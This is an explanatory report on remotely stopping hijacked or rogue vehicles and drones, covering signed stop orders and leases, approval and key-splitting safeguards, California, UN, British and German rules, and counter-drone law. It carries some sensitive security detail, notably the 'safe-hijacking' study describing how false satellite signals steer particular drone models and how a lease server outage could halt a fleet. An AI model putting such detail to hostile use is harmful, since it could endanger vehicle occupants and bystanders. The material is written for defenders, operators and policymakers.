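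Later locks accept different codes for different groups of weapons, so one stolen code doesn't unlock them all. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists models that range from four-digit switches to 12-digit ones that lock up after a limited number of wrong attempts. A vehicle's stop unit should not lock up this way, because anyone within radio range could send wrong codes until it did, and the operator would lose the remote stop. The unit can ignore invalid orders instead, because a good digital signature is practically impossible to guess.

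A good lock is also useless if its code is easy to guess. Bellovin's talk mentions that the launch code for American strategic missiles was once 00000000. But in an earlier message, *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he cautioned that the best-known account of this confuses permissive action links with other control systems.

A permissive action link blocks use of a weapon until someone enters the code. A lease also makes that permission expire, as Zittrain proposed for exported weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the aim of such measures as allowing authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised use. A shorter lease is better at preventing unauthorised use but makes authorised use less reliable.

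### How long a lease should last

Suppose the vehicles renew their leases every minute, and the network or the lease server fails four times a year for an average of 10 minutes. If the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare, then:

fleet-wide stops per year = 4 × e^(−lease in minutes ÷ 10)

For a 15-minute lease, this is 4 × e^(−1.5), or about 0.9.

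| Lease | Longest a thief can keep driving | Distance at 50 km/h | Fleet-wide stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 km | 2.4 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 12.5 km | 0.9 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 km | 0.2 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 km | 0.01 |

Lengthening the lease from 15 minutes to 60 gives a thief four times as long but makes fleet-wide stops about 90 times rarer. For a robotaxi fleet that also has a stop order, the 60-minute lease is probably better, because the thief gets the full hour only by blocking the order. Even a 5-minute lease would be far too slow to stop someone driving at a crowd.

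The 0.01 figure depends heavily on the assumption about long outages. If a major network failure lasting more than an hour also happened once every five years, the 60-minute lease would cause about 0.21 fleet-wide stops a year. An operator should therefore check its own records for the longest outages, because they can't be estimated well from the average.

An attacker can also make an outage last until leases expire. Knocking out the lease server for an hour would stop every vehicle on a 60-minute lease, without a forged order. An intruder who controlled the server could do the same by refusing renewals, and a limit on the number of stop orders would not help because the intruder would send none. To reduce this risk, the operator can run a second lease server on a different network with different staff, and keep offline an emergency key that extends the leases of all vehicles except those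 the operator believes stolen.

Varying the length of the leases reduces the disruption from a long outage. If 1,000 cars have leases of 45 to 75 minutes, they park over half an hour, at about 33 a minute, instead of all looking for a space at once. In hired vans, the stop unit can be set to check the lease only when someone starts the engine, so an outage strands parked vans but doesn't affect moving ones.

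### Limits on what one person can do

A genuine signature doesn't protect a fleet from an employee who misuses the system or a thief with a stolen login. The simplest protection is to require a second person's approval, which would have frustrated the intruder who disabled cars in Texas with a former colleague's password. The vehicle itself should check for two signatures made with different keys. If only a website enforces the rule, an intruder may be able to bypass it, as researchers did with the second login check on Subaru's staff site.

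Splitting a key goes further, because no single device ever holds all of it. Early nuclear locks used a crude version in which each of two custodians knew two digits of a four-digit code, so either one had only 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000. With modern threshold signatures, any two of three devices can sign an order together, while one device alone reveals nothing useful about the key.

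A spare device also makes the system more dependable. If each key holder is reachable within a minute 95% of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs two particular people works 90% of the time, while one that needs any two out of three works 99% of the time.

A vehicle can't limit how many others stop, because it has no record of the orders they receive. The hardware security module therefore has to count the orders it signs. Each order should name only one vehicle. The Army system's single switch for stopping all eight drones is useful on a test range, but an attacker would gain the most from forging an equivalent order for a city's robotaxis.

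The module can delay orders that are not urgent. For example, if a customer has missed a payment on a van, it can hold the immobiliser order for a day while the operator notifies the customer, who then has time to report a mistake.

A tamper-evident log makes misuse harder to hide. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the operator should send the latest hash to an outside organisation every few minutes.

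The delays below are examples, and an operator should measure its own.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | About 30 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 420 metres |
| Key split among three devices | A few seconds if the devices are online; hours if they are in safes |
| Cap of 5% of the fleet every 10 minutes | No delay for the first 5%; just over three hours for the whole fleet |
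| Waiting period for non-urgent orders | One day |
| Tamper-evident log | A fraction of a second |

Applying all of these safeguards to every order would make the stop useless in an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop a single moving vehicle immediately, but require two people to stop more than one. The operator also needs a way to exceed the cap during an attack on the whole fleet, for example with approval from three of five key holders. If the main log is unavailable, the module should record urgent orders in its own memory so that the stop can still go ahead.

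### Restarting vehicles without helping the attacker

A hijacker who can forge a restart order can undo the stop, so restart orders need the same checks as stop orders and a separate key. Each restart order should also apply to only one vehicle. The Army system has only a "revive all" switch, so restoring power to some of the drones briefly restores it to the others too. *Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation* (Uddin, Ahad and Kafi, 2023) describes a switch that can stop 16 drones and restart them individually or all at once, but a fleet operator should leave out the second option.

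Before a hijacked vehicle restarts, a technician should compare its software with the approved version, because altered software may let the intruder back in. The restart must not reset the order number to zero, because the vehicle could then obey old orders again if their expiry check failed. At 10 minutes per vehicle, 50 technicians would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check 1,000 vehicles, plus travel time.

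Recovery is harder if the attacker has stolen the key that signs stop orders, because the attacker could stop any vehicle again as soon as it restarts. Each vehicle should therefore also hold the public half of a master key. The operator would keep the private half offline and use it only to approve replacement signing keys. Fetching it might take hours, but without it technicians might have to replace the stop unit in every vehicle.

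Some vehicles will be out of radio contact and need restarting on the spot. A technician can do this by entering a code that works once, on one vehicle, and expires within the hour. This is safer than a hidden reset button, which a thief could also use. Call-centre staff should not be able to issue the code on their own, because a thief can phone and claim to be a stranded customer.

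## Deciding who may give the order, and what the law requires

A hired van may have an owner, a separate company that runs it, and a maker that can connect to it over the internet. The police or a government may also want to stop it. Strong encryption offers little protection if whoever holds the key is poorly informed or has a motive to misuse it.

### Comparing the possible holders

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge of the situation | Accountability | Temptation to misuse the control |
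|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Fast, but only after noticing the theft | Knows who should have the vehicle, but can't see the traffic around it | Ordinary courts | Harassing a former partner, or forcing a hirer to pay |
| Operator | Seconds, if staff are on duty | Can see the vehicle's cameras, route and condition | Regulators, customers and courts | Keeping vehicles running to protect revenue |
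| Maker | Seconds to send an order, but perhaps hours to establish the facts | Understands the software, but may not know what the vehicle is doing | Contracts and product law, perhaps in another country | Gaining an advantage in a dispute over payment or repairs |
| Police | Minutes, through a dispatcher | Can see the scene, but not the vehicle's systems | Courts and oversight bodies, usually afterwards | Stopping people without good grounds |
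| National government | Hours, unless it has prepared | May have intelligence about attacks on several companies | Weak if it keeps its reasons secret | Halting transport to a protest, or putting pressure on another country |

The operator should normally send the order, because it has the best view of the vehicle and its surroundings. But the operator may be slow to stop a profitable service, so the police and emergency services need a quick way to request a stop. The maker should need the operator's approval to stop a customer's vehicle.

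This arrangement fails if an intruder controls the operator's systems. To prepare for that, the operator could give one of its emergency fleet-wide keys to an outside body, such as a regulator, which could then help stop the fleet but couldn't stop it alone.

### California's 2026 rules

California has detailed rules on how officials can have a driverless car stopped or moved. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the state law, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching regulations in April. The law and the regulations both place the duties on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that installs self-driving technology in another maker's car. Waymo is therefore both manufacturer and operator. A company that runs cars with someone else's technology needs a contract that specifies who will answer the emergency services.

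The California DMV's deployment rules require a company to certify that its remote staff can immobilise a driverless car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. In effect, the law requires a remote stop controlled by the company's staff.

Officials must be able to reach those staff within 30 seconds, either on a dedicated telephone line or through a voice link in the car. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. A company would need many staff to meet the 30-second limit in an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when city dispatchers struggled to get through to Waymo. If dispatchers made 30 calls in ten minutes and each lasted five minutes, about 15 staff would be on the phone at any moment.

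Dispatchers, police officers and firefighters can also send the company an emergency geofencing message. It specifies an area, for example by street address or junction, and how long cars should stay away. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute limit applies to sending that direction, and the regulation sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule, under which cars may not enter the area and any already inside must leave. An earlier draft from the California DMV (2025) did prohibit driverless cars from operating in the area until the public agency let them return. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department narrowed the rule after commenters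 objected that it went beyond the state law.

If a company sends the direction on time but a car loses its connection and drives into the area anyway, the company would have met the two-minute duty. The department could still restrict or suspend its permit if it judged that the cars posed an unreasonable risk.

The press release also lists access to manual overrides, but the regulation requires this access only for cars that have an override. Police and firefighters must be able to use the override to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them. If a car has no override, they depend on the remote staff or a tow truck.

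Companies must also report immobilised vehicles every quarter. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines these as driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane, can't continue, and need someone to retrieve or drive them. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives off by itself, does not count. Many of the stoppages in the blackout would therefore probably have gone unreported, so a city that wants to know how often robotaxis block its streets should keep its own records.

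The department's certification rules on emergency response cover vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). State law still requires makers of heavier driverless trucks to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds, have staff who can immobilise the truck, and obey the two-minute rule, but it does not require them to provide the voice link or access to an override.

Courts may strike down some of these requirements. The legal blog Inside Global Tech argues that design requirements such as the voice link may intrude on matters that federal vehicle law controls.

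### Sending the order to the company

In California, an official's order goes to the company rather than directly to the car. The main benefit is that the police don't need a key. The state has hundreds of police and fire agencies, and if each could stop any robotaxi directly, an attacker would only need to break into the least secure one. Company staff can also question an order that looks mistaken and check the cameras before a car moves, which might have kept the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the woman.

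This arrangement adds delay, which matters most with a hijacked car, and makes the official dependent on the company. If the company's phone lines or servers fail, the official has no other remote way to stop its cars. If a hijacker controls those servers, the company may be unable to carry out the order. The arrangement therefore suits fires and road closures much better than a hijacking of the whole fleet.

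Geofencing messages could also be faked. They can be sent by any "commonly available communication methods", and the definition includes no way to check who sent them. Someone who imitated a dispatcher could clear a company's robotaxis from a district. When an agency asks to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to give it the necessary information. The company should use that time to agree on a code and a callback number with the agency. It can then obey a message about one junction immediately, but call back to confirm a message about half the city within the two minutes allowed.

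### UN rules for cars

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other places must meet UN vehicle regulations that their governments have chosen to apply. The United States has its own federal standards.

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a model's life. They must assess threats such as attacks through back-end servers and abuse by their own staff, and watch for attacks on vehicles they have already sold.

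UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to protect software updates from tampering and to inform the user before installing one. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or reach a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the installation finishes. An update can therefore temporarily immobilise a vehicle, so an operator should insist on choosing when its fleet installs updates.

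UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving in cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, it relies more on the maker's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Under the treaty behind these regulations, a new regulation does not bind a country that has given notice of its disagreement (United Nations, 2026).

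The two procedures in Regulation 185 that most resemble a remote stop are fallback and deactivation. In fallback, the vehicle brings itself to a condition similar to a safe state, which a May 2026 draft listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls a "mitigated risk condition". Deactivation hands the driving to a person inside, which is dangerous if that person is asleep or has too little time to take over. A later proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require fallback instead when time is short.

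None of the three regulations appears to require a remote stop. Fallback is the vehicle's own response to a problem, and deactivation needs someone aboard who can drive. If a maker fits a remote stop, Regulation 155 requires the maker to protect that connection like any other. UN approval is therefore not evidence that a vehicle has a remote stop, and a buyer that wants one should ask for it in the contract.

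### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and can fine a company or order it to correct a fault. The act also contains powers to stop and seize vehicles. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

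The act does not require a remote stop, though the detailed rules for operators could. Suspending an authorisation makes it unlawful to use the vehicles in self-driving mode but does not stop a hijacker, so the operator still needs a technical way to stop the vehicles.

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles does require one. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the vehicle's self-driving function at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a safe state. Passengers must be able to do the same. As in California, the law leaves control with the people running the vehicle and doesn't give the police their own means of deactivating it.

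### Drone rules on lost links and termination

The European Union's product rules cover lost links for most of the common drone classes. If a drone in classes C1 to C3 loses its link, it must either recover the link predictably or end the flight in a way that limits harm to others.

Classes C5 and C6 are for riskier flights, such as those over closed-off ground in a town or beyond the pilot's sight. These drones must also have a system that lets the pilot terminate the flight. It must work independently of the automatic flight control, force the drone down and prevent it from flying onward under power. Military test ranges use the same principle of separate hardware.

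American rules give the pilot more of the responsibility. Part 107, the FAA's main set of rules for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), does not require a termination system. The pilot must check the control link before take-off and ensure that losing control of the drone would not create an undue hazard. Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need further approval, and the FAA proposed separate rules for them in August 2025.

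An operator that flies drones in both Europe and the United States would benefit from buying ones that meet the European standard, because the duty under American law is hard to meet near people without a reliable way to bring the drone down.

### The US impaired-driving mandate

New cars will not start coming with a kill switch that the government can operate in 2027, although many Americans believe they will. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's (2026) *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* both corrected this belief in July.

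The belief comes from section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law. It required NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects a drunk or impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The detection must be passive, so the driver does not have to blow into a tube or do anything else. The car would make the decision using its own sensors. The law's definition of the technology, quoted in NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), does not require a remote command or give the government any access.

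NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for the rule. In February 2026 it told Congress that it knew of no commercially available technology that detected drunk drivers accurately and passively, and gave no date for a rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that the agency had still issued none by 24 October. Because the law gives carmakers at least two years to comply once the rule is final, the rule can't apply to cars built in 2027.

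Congress has so far kept the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding it, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* that in July Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal it.

The critics still have some good points, starting with accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. That looks like an underestimate, because if the system checked the driver once per trip and was wrong once in 1,000 checks, it would make about 227 million errors a year. Some of these errors would stop sober drivers, and others would miss drunk ones.

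If a car wrongly classifies its driver as drunk, the driver would also need a way to get it moving again. Representative Thomas Massie asked how a driver could appeal and whether that would mean pressing a button or talking to an AI, according to Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026). The law leaves this open. A wrongful lockout could endanger someone fleeing a wildfire or an attacker, so the rule should include an emergency override.

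NHTSA is worried about what the car should do if it detects impairment while moving, since stopping in a lane could cause a crash. It also lists cybersecurity and privacy as unresolved issues. The definition does not prevent data sharing, although the head of a distillers' trade group told reporters that no data would be shared.

Perry argues, according to Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch*, that a car able to disable itself would need little change for the government to disable it remotely. This is speculation about a future law, but the engineering point is fair, because a component that can prevent a car from starting becomes a remote immobiliser if someone connects it to the car's modem. NHTSA could address much of this concern by requiring that the component be unable to receive commands from outside the car.

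### Limits on Chinese vehicles

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule against connected passenger vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian technology. Its limits on software begin with 2027 models, and its limits on communications hardware begin with 2030 models. The rule addresses concerns about both spying and remote control of the vehicles.

The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* would put similar limits into law and widen them. As introduced in April, the bill would ban vehicles and software from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from 1 January 2027, and hardware from 2030. It would also ban vehicles from any maker in which companies from those countries hold more than 15%. It has no weight limit, so it would cover buses such as Yutong's, which the 2025 rule does not cover. The penalty for each breach would be at least $1.5 million or five times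 the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The bill is not yet law. A Senate committee approved it by voice vote on 22 July, according to ASA's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act*. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) reported that the sponsors announced an agreement with House and Senate leaders on 2 December and want to pass the bill before this Congress ends. AutoSpies' *Congress Strikes Bipartisan Deal to Slam the Door on Chinese Cars*, citing CNBC, said a House vote was expected the following week and described a 15-year ban that the Commerce Department could extend.

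According to AutoSpies' *Want a $25,000 Chinese EV In Your Driveway*, which relays reporting by Politico, negotiators have made allowances for passive shareholders, which helps Mercedes-Benz, and have dropped batteries from the list but kept the electronics that manage them. That distinction is sensible for a remote stop because, of the two, only the electronics can cut a vehicle's power. President Trump's position is uncertain, since he has suggested letting Chinese carmakers build factories in the United States.

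The best argument for a ban by country of origin is that even testing every function of a vehicle can't show what its maker would do in a war. A software update could make a harmless vehicle dangerous, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

The effort to restrict Chinese vehicles clearly has motives besides security. Senator Ted Cruz objected that the ownership limit could amount to protectionism, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Senate Panel Advances Chinese Vehicle Crackdown With Mercedes-Benz Stakes*. Ford and General Motors gave statements for the sponsors' press release. One sponsor, Senator Bernie Moreno, told CBS News that the fate of the American car industry depended on keeping Chinese vehicles out (*Slotkin, Moreno introduce bill intended to ban connected vehicles from China*).

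A more important objection for fleet operators is that a ban based on origin does not cover domestic remote control. The bill would not address a flaw like the one in Subaru's staff website, or limit what an American maker could do to a customer's vehicle or what the US government could order that maker to do.

The bill's test for exempting a banned product could apply more widely. The Commerce Department would need clear and convincing evidence that the product posed no undue risk of "remote manipulation or operation". Buyers should ask every maker, whatever its nationality, who can stop the vehicle and from which country.

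### Rights of owners and passengers

An owner can lose the use of a self-driving car without having done anything wrong. California requires makers to prevent a privately owned car from driving itself on public roads until it has the latest safety and map updates. The rule works much like a permission lease. The owner can still drive the car manually if it has a steering wheel.

If the DMV suspends a maker's permit, the maker must tell the affected owners why. The maker, not the owners, has the right to a hearing, and must request it within five days of an immediate suspension. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days, and the suspension stays in force in the meantime. Owners should therefore check whether their purchase contract entitles them to compensation or a replacement vehicle.

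From 2028, section 28202 of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires a connected car to show people inside when someone outside has used its connected service or looked up its location. The notice is most useful against a former partner who still has the car's app.

A separate question is whether police orders need a warrant. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally can't stop a car at random to check the driver's papers. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), it ruled that a traffic stop also seizes the passengers, who can therefore challenge it in court. The same limits would probably apply if the police told an operator to halt a particular robotaxi, although the courts do not appear to have decided such a case. Clearing every car from the area around a fire is much easier to justify, because it doesn't single anyone out.

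An operator should not hand over records of a passenger's past trips just because an officer has a valid reason to stop the car. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant for a week's worth of a suspect's phone location records.

When a dispute is over money, there is time to warn the customer before disabling the car. California requires such warnings from used-car dealers who lend to their own customers and fit devices that prevent a car from starting. The dealer must warn the customer days in advance and again at least 48 hours before disabling the car, and must let the customer start it for 24 hours in an emergency. Hire companies anywhere could adopt the same terms for their immobilisers.

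An emergency stop can't wait for notice or an appeal, so safeguards for the people affected have to come immediately afterwards. Remote staff should tell passengers why the car has stopped and whether it is safe to get out. The operator's log of stop orders should also include the legal ground for any official request. Within an hour or so, someone who did not approve the order should review it and have the power to release the vehicle, because an appeal that takes three weeks doesn't help a person stranded at the roadside.

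## Stopping a drone or car whose operator cannot or will not

A remote stop works only if the vehicle has one and the attacker doesn't control it. Someone who has built a drone to drop explosives won't land it when ordered to, and an intruder who has taken over a robotaxi company's servers can block the company's stop orders. The police then have to stop the vehicle from outside. Rout and Kumar point out that authorities often announce temporary flight restrictions, for example over a large crowd, but have few ways to enforce them against a drone that violates them.

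### Ways to stop a drone

Jamming the command link cuts off the pilot. Depending on its lost-link behaviour, the drone may then land, fly home, or hover above the crowd that the police are trying to protect. A drone flying a stored route may not need the link.

Jammers also disrupt other people's radios. The best recent evidence comes from phone jammers in prisons. *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC’s Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules* (Keith, 2026) reports that CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, said tests at a South Carolina prison had shown jammers interfering with lawful communications inside and outside the prison. CTIA represents the companies whose networks would suffer, but the claim is plausible because radio waves can travel beyond the prison's boundaries. A week after CTIA's filing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use,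 voted to let state prisons jam phones anyway, according to *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (Neenan, 2026).

In a takeover of the command link, the defender's equipment replaces the pilot's controller and lands the drone somewhere safe. Parascandola reports in *NYPD authorized to take out rogue drones flying over the U.S. Open* that authorities grounded more than 100 drones at World Cup games in 2026, and that police sources said most of the drones they had taken over electronically belonged to hobbyists. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports more than 600 drone incursions around American venues by 20 June, nine days into the tournament. The two figures may cover different places and periods, so they don't give a success rate.

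Nets avoid most radio problems, but a net gun on the ground reaches only about 100 metres. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) notes that getting close enough could take several minutes at a large airport. An interceptor drone can get there faster. tbot's *Anti-Drone Tech Hits FIFA World Cup* (2026) describes one that weighs about 40 pounds (18 kilograms), fires a net when a person authorises it, and can tow away a drone of up to 13 pounds (6 kilograms).

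| Method | Reliability | Risk to bystanders | Effect on other radio users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Good if the drone needs its pilot; poor if it follows a stored route | Moderate, because the drone may drift or land among people | High; may disrupt Wi-Fi, phones or satellite navigation |
| Takeover of the command link | Good on models the equipment recognises; poor against sound encryption | Low, because the defender chooses the landing place | Usually low |
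| False satellite signals | Varies with the drone's programming | Moderate, because the drone may hit something on the way | High; may mislead aircraft and other receivers |
| Net | Good at close range | Low if an interceptor tows the drone away; higher if it falls | Very low |
| Gunfire, laser or collision | Good after a hit, but small drones are hard to hit | High, from debris, stray shots and any explosives on board | Very low |

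These ratings are judgements, because little public data compares the methods under the same conditions. The US Department of Homeland Security tested drone-stopping products with police officers in September 2026, but its announcement (*DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement*, Newsroom America, 2026) included no results. A police force should therefore ask for the full test report or run its own trial before buying.

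### The safe-hijacking study

If a drone is carrying explosives, forcing it to hover or crash leaves them in the protected area. Noh and colleagues looked for a way to lead such a drone somewhere harmless, which they called "safe-hijacking". They used false satellite signals, which make a drone correct for a movement that isn't happening. The defender's options depended largely on each drone's fail-safe, its programmed response to losing satellite navigation.

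| Response to losing the satellite signal | Response when a signal returns | Models | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers | Hovers using the satellite position | DJI Phantom 3 Standard, DJI Phantom 4 | Lead it in any direction |
| Hovers | Resumes its route | Parrot Bebop 2 | Lead it away by exploiting how it returns to its route |
| Hovers | Ignores satellites until the pilot intervenes | 3DR Solo | Lead it away only without triggering the fail-safe |
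| Lands | Not applicable | None found | Lead it away only without triggering the fail-safe |

The team tested the two Phantoms and the Bebop outdoors, with government approval, ten times each. The Phantom 3 flew within about 19 degrees of the intended direction, the Bebop within 10 and the Phantom 4 within 3. After 500 metres, an error of 19 degrees would put a drone about 170 metres to one side, and an error of 3 degrees about 26 metres. A defender who is tracking the drone can correct the error along the way.

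The evidence for the 3DR Solo is weaker because the team hijacked it only in a simulator, where the errors stayed below 9 degrees. Ten times a second, the Solo compares its speed according to satellite signals with its speed according to its motion sensors, and it stops relying on the satellites if the two keep differing for about a second. Noh and colleagues argued that attackers would also want this kind of tolerance, since false alarms in city streets could otherwise ruin their mission. But an attacker who expects false signals could use a drone that navigates by camera.

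To use this method, the defender also has to detect the drone, identify its model, jam its pilot's controller and know in advance how that model behaves. In the Bebop trials, the team knew where the drone was heading, which a real defender would have to estimate.

If the police jam satellite navigation around a drone like the Solo, it enters its fail-safe and they can no longer lead it away with false signals, so they should identify the model before they start jamming, if they have time.

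Noh and colleagues suggested using a directional antenna, low power and accurate time signals to limit the harm to other users. They also argued that false signals would be safe at an airport, because airports already halt flights when they detect a drone and waiting aircraft can stay above the transmitter's range. That is reasonable for airliners, but a rescue helicopter might still have to fly low nearby.

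The study acknowledges that a thief could use the same technique on a delivery drone. A legitimate operator should therefore prefer a drone that, like the Solo, doesn't automatically trust a satellite signal that has just returned. That safeguard would also make the drone harder for the police to lead away.

### What autonomous and fibre-optic drones have changed

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a very thin cable as it flies, and its pilot sends commands and receives pictures through the cable. Russia and Ukraine have both used such drones heavily. MAG Aerospace, a defence contractor with a commercial interest in the threat, says that jammers can't break the link, false satellite signals don't mislead a pilot who steers by camera, and radio scanners can't detect the drone. The cable adds weight and can snag or snap.

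Autonomous drones cause similar problems without a cable. Software that recognises a target in camera images can keep steering the drone towards it after the drone has lost both contact with its pilot and satellite positioning.

A defender's main options against either type are to catch the drone in a net or destroy it, and the defender has to find it by radar, camera or sound. Radar can detect the echo of spinning propellers, which helps distinguish a drone from a bird. Radio-based equipment is still useful because most drones that police take over belong to hobbyists, but a stadium that relies on it alone has little protection against a well-prepared attacker.

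### Ways to stop a car

The police should normally start by asking the operator to stop the car. If the operator doesn't answer or has lost control of its servers, the police need to stop the car physically. They should not jam its mobile connection, because this could block a genuine stop order while the hijacked software keeps driving.

Police can box a car in by surrounding it with their vehicles and slowing down together. This should be easy with a robotaxi that is working normally, because its software avoids hitting the vehicle in front, but the car may still behave unexpectedly. In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped an empty Cruise car that had no headlights on, and it drove off across the junction before stopping again. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place.

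Police have to reach a hijacked car before they can stop it, which may take minutes, and the car might ram their vehicles. Spike strips can slow the car by deflating its tyres, but it can keep going on flat tyres for some distance.

Fixed barriers have the best published tests. Under the American standard ASTM F2656, a barrier earns an M50 rating by stopping a truck of about 6.8 tonnes at 50 mph (80 km/h). The truck's kinetic energy is ½ × 6,800 × 22.4², or about 1.7 million joules. A 2.3-tonne robotaxi at 108 km/h has about 1.0 million joules, so a barrier with this rating should stop it, though the impact could kill anyone inside. Barriers protect only places that already have them. New York's police, for example, planned concrete barriers around the 2026 US Open tennis tournament.

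There is little public evidence that devices for disabling a car's electronics are effective. In 2013 the British company e2v demonstrated RF Safe-Stop, which directs strong radio pulses at a car to disrupt its electronics. The engine of a car approaching at about 15 mph (24 km/h) cut out, and the car rolled to a halt. The company gave a range of up to 50 metres. A car at 108 km/h would cross that distance in 1.7 seconds and, without its motor, would roll on far beyond it.

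The demonstration used ordinary cars with drivers, who could still steer and brake. In a driverless car, the pulses might also knock out the computer, and then nothing would control the steering or brakes. The pulses also affected recording equipment inside the test car, so they might harm other electronics nearby, including medical devices. No published test appears to show that such a device can safely stop a driverless car at speed, so a police force should not rely on one.

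### Who may lawfully stop a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and taking one over can break the laws against aircraft piracy and computer hacking. For years only a few federal agencies had an exemption. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025, extended a similar exemption to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. Their exemption expires at the end of 2031.

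Officers need only an online course to detect drones and warn their pilots, but they must complete a two-week residential course at an FBI centre to stop drones at places other than prisons. The FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). A senior official must approve each operation. The officers' agency must notify the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of activating equipment that can stop a drone, and report any action against a drone within 48 hours.

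The federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), requires officers to identify a credible threat before acting and to use the least disruptive means that will work. They must not do anything that would endanger the public more than the drone does. New York's police were the first local force authorized to act independently at a major public event, the US Open in August 2026.

Agencies may use any product in an approved category until the government lists specific products in that category, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). But the temporary radio permission in the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) covers only listed products, so an agency with an unlisted jammer would need separate permission. The temporary permission began on 2 July and lasts 180 days, expiring around 29 December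 2026 unless the FCC renews it.

Section 333 of the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with authorised radio communications. The SAFER SKIES Act sets aside the laws on aircraft piracy, aircraft sabotage, hacking, wiretapping and satellite interference, but doesn't mention section 333. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) acknowledges this omission, but concludes that police acting under the new law share the federal government's immunity.

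CTIA asked the FCC to reconsider in August. It argues that Congress chose not to grant this exemption and that local police act independently, not as federal agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The omission is a good argument for CTIA's reading. But Congress expressly allowed these agencies to interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, and that power would mean little if section 333 still banned its use.

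The act gives no such powers to private companies, except contractors that run prisons. A power company that finds a strange drone over its substation can watch it by camera and call the police, but the act does not allow it to jam or capture the drone. The act covers only aircraft, so it does not allow the police to jam a hijacked car.

In Britain, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets a police officer order a pilot to land a drone if the officer reasonably suspects the drone is involved in an offence. To interfere with the drone itself, the police can seek a senior officer's authorisation under the Police Act 1997, an adapted general power that also covers interference with other property and radio signals. The United States instead created a separate system with its own training and equipment lists.

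### Hardening and lawful access

The defences that stop hijackers from taking over a drone also stop the police from doing so. Signed commands keep outsiders from controlling it through its link, and a downward camera lets it detect false satellite signals. If the drone can also navigate safely without its link, jamming achieves little, and the police are left with nets and gunfire. The American rule calls for the least disruptive means that will work, so better security can make a more dangerous method the lawful choice.

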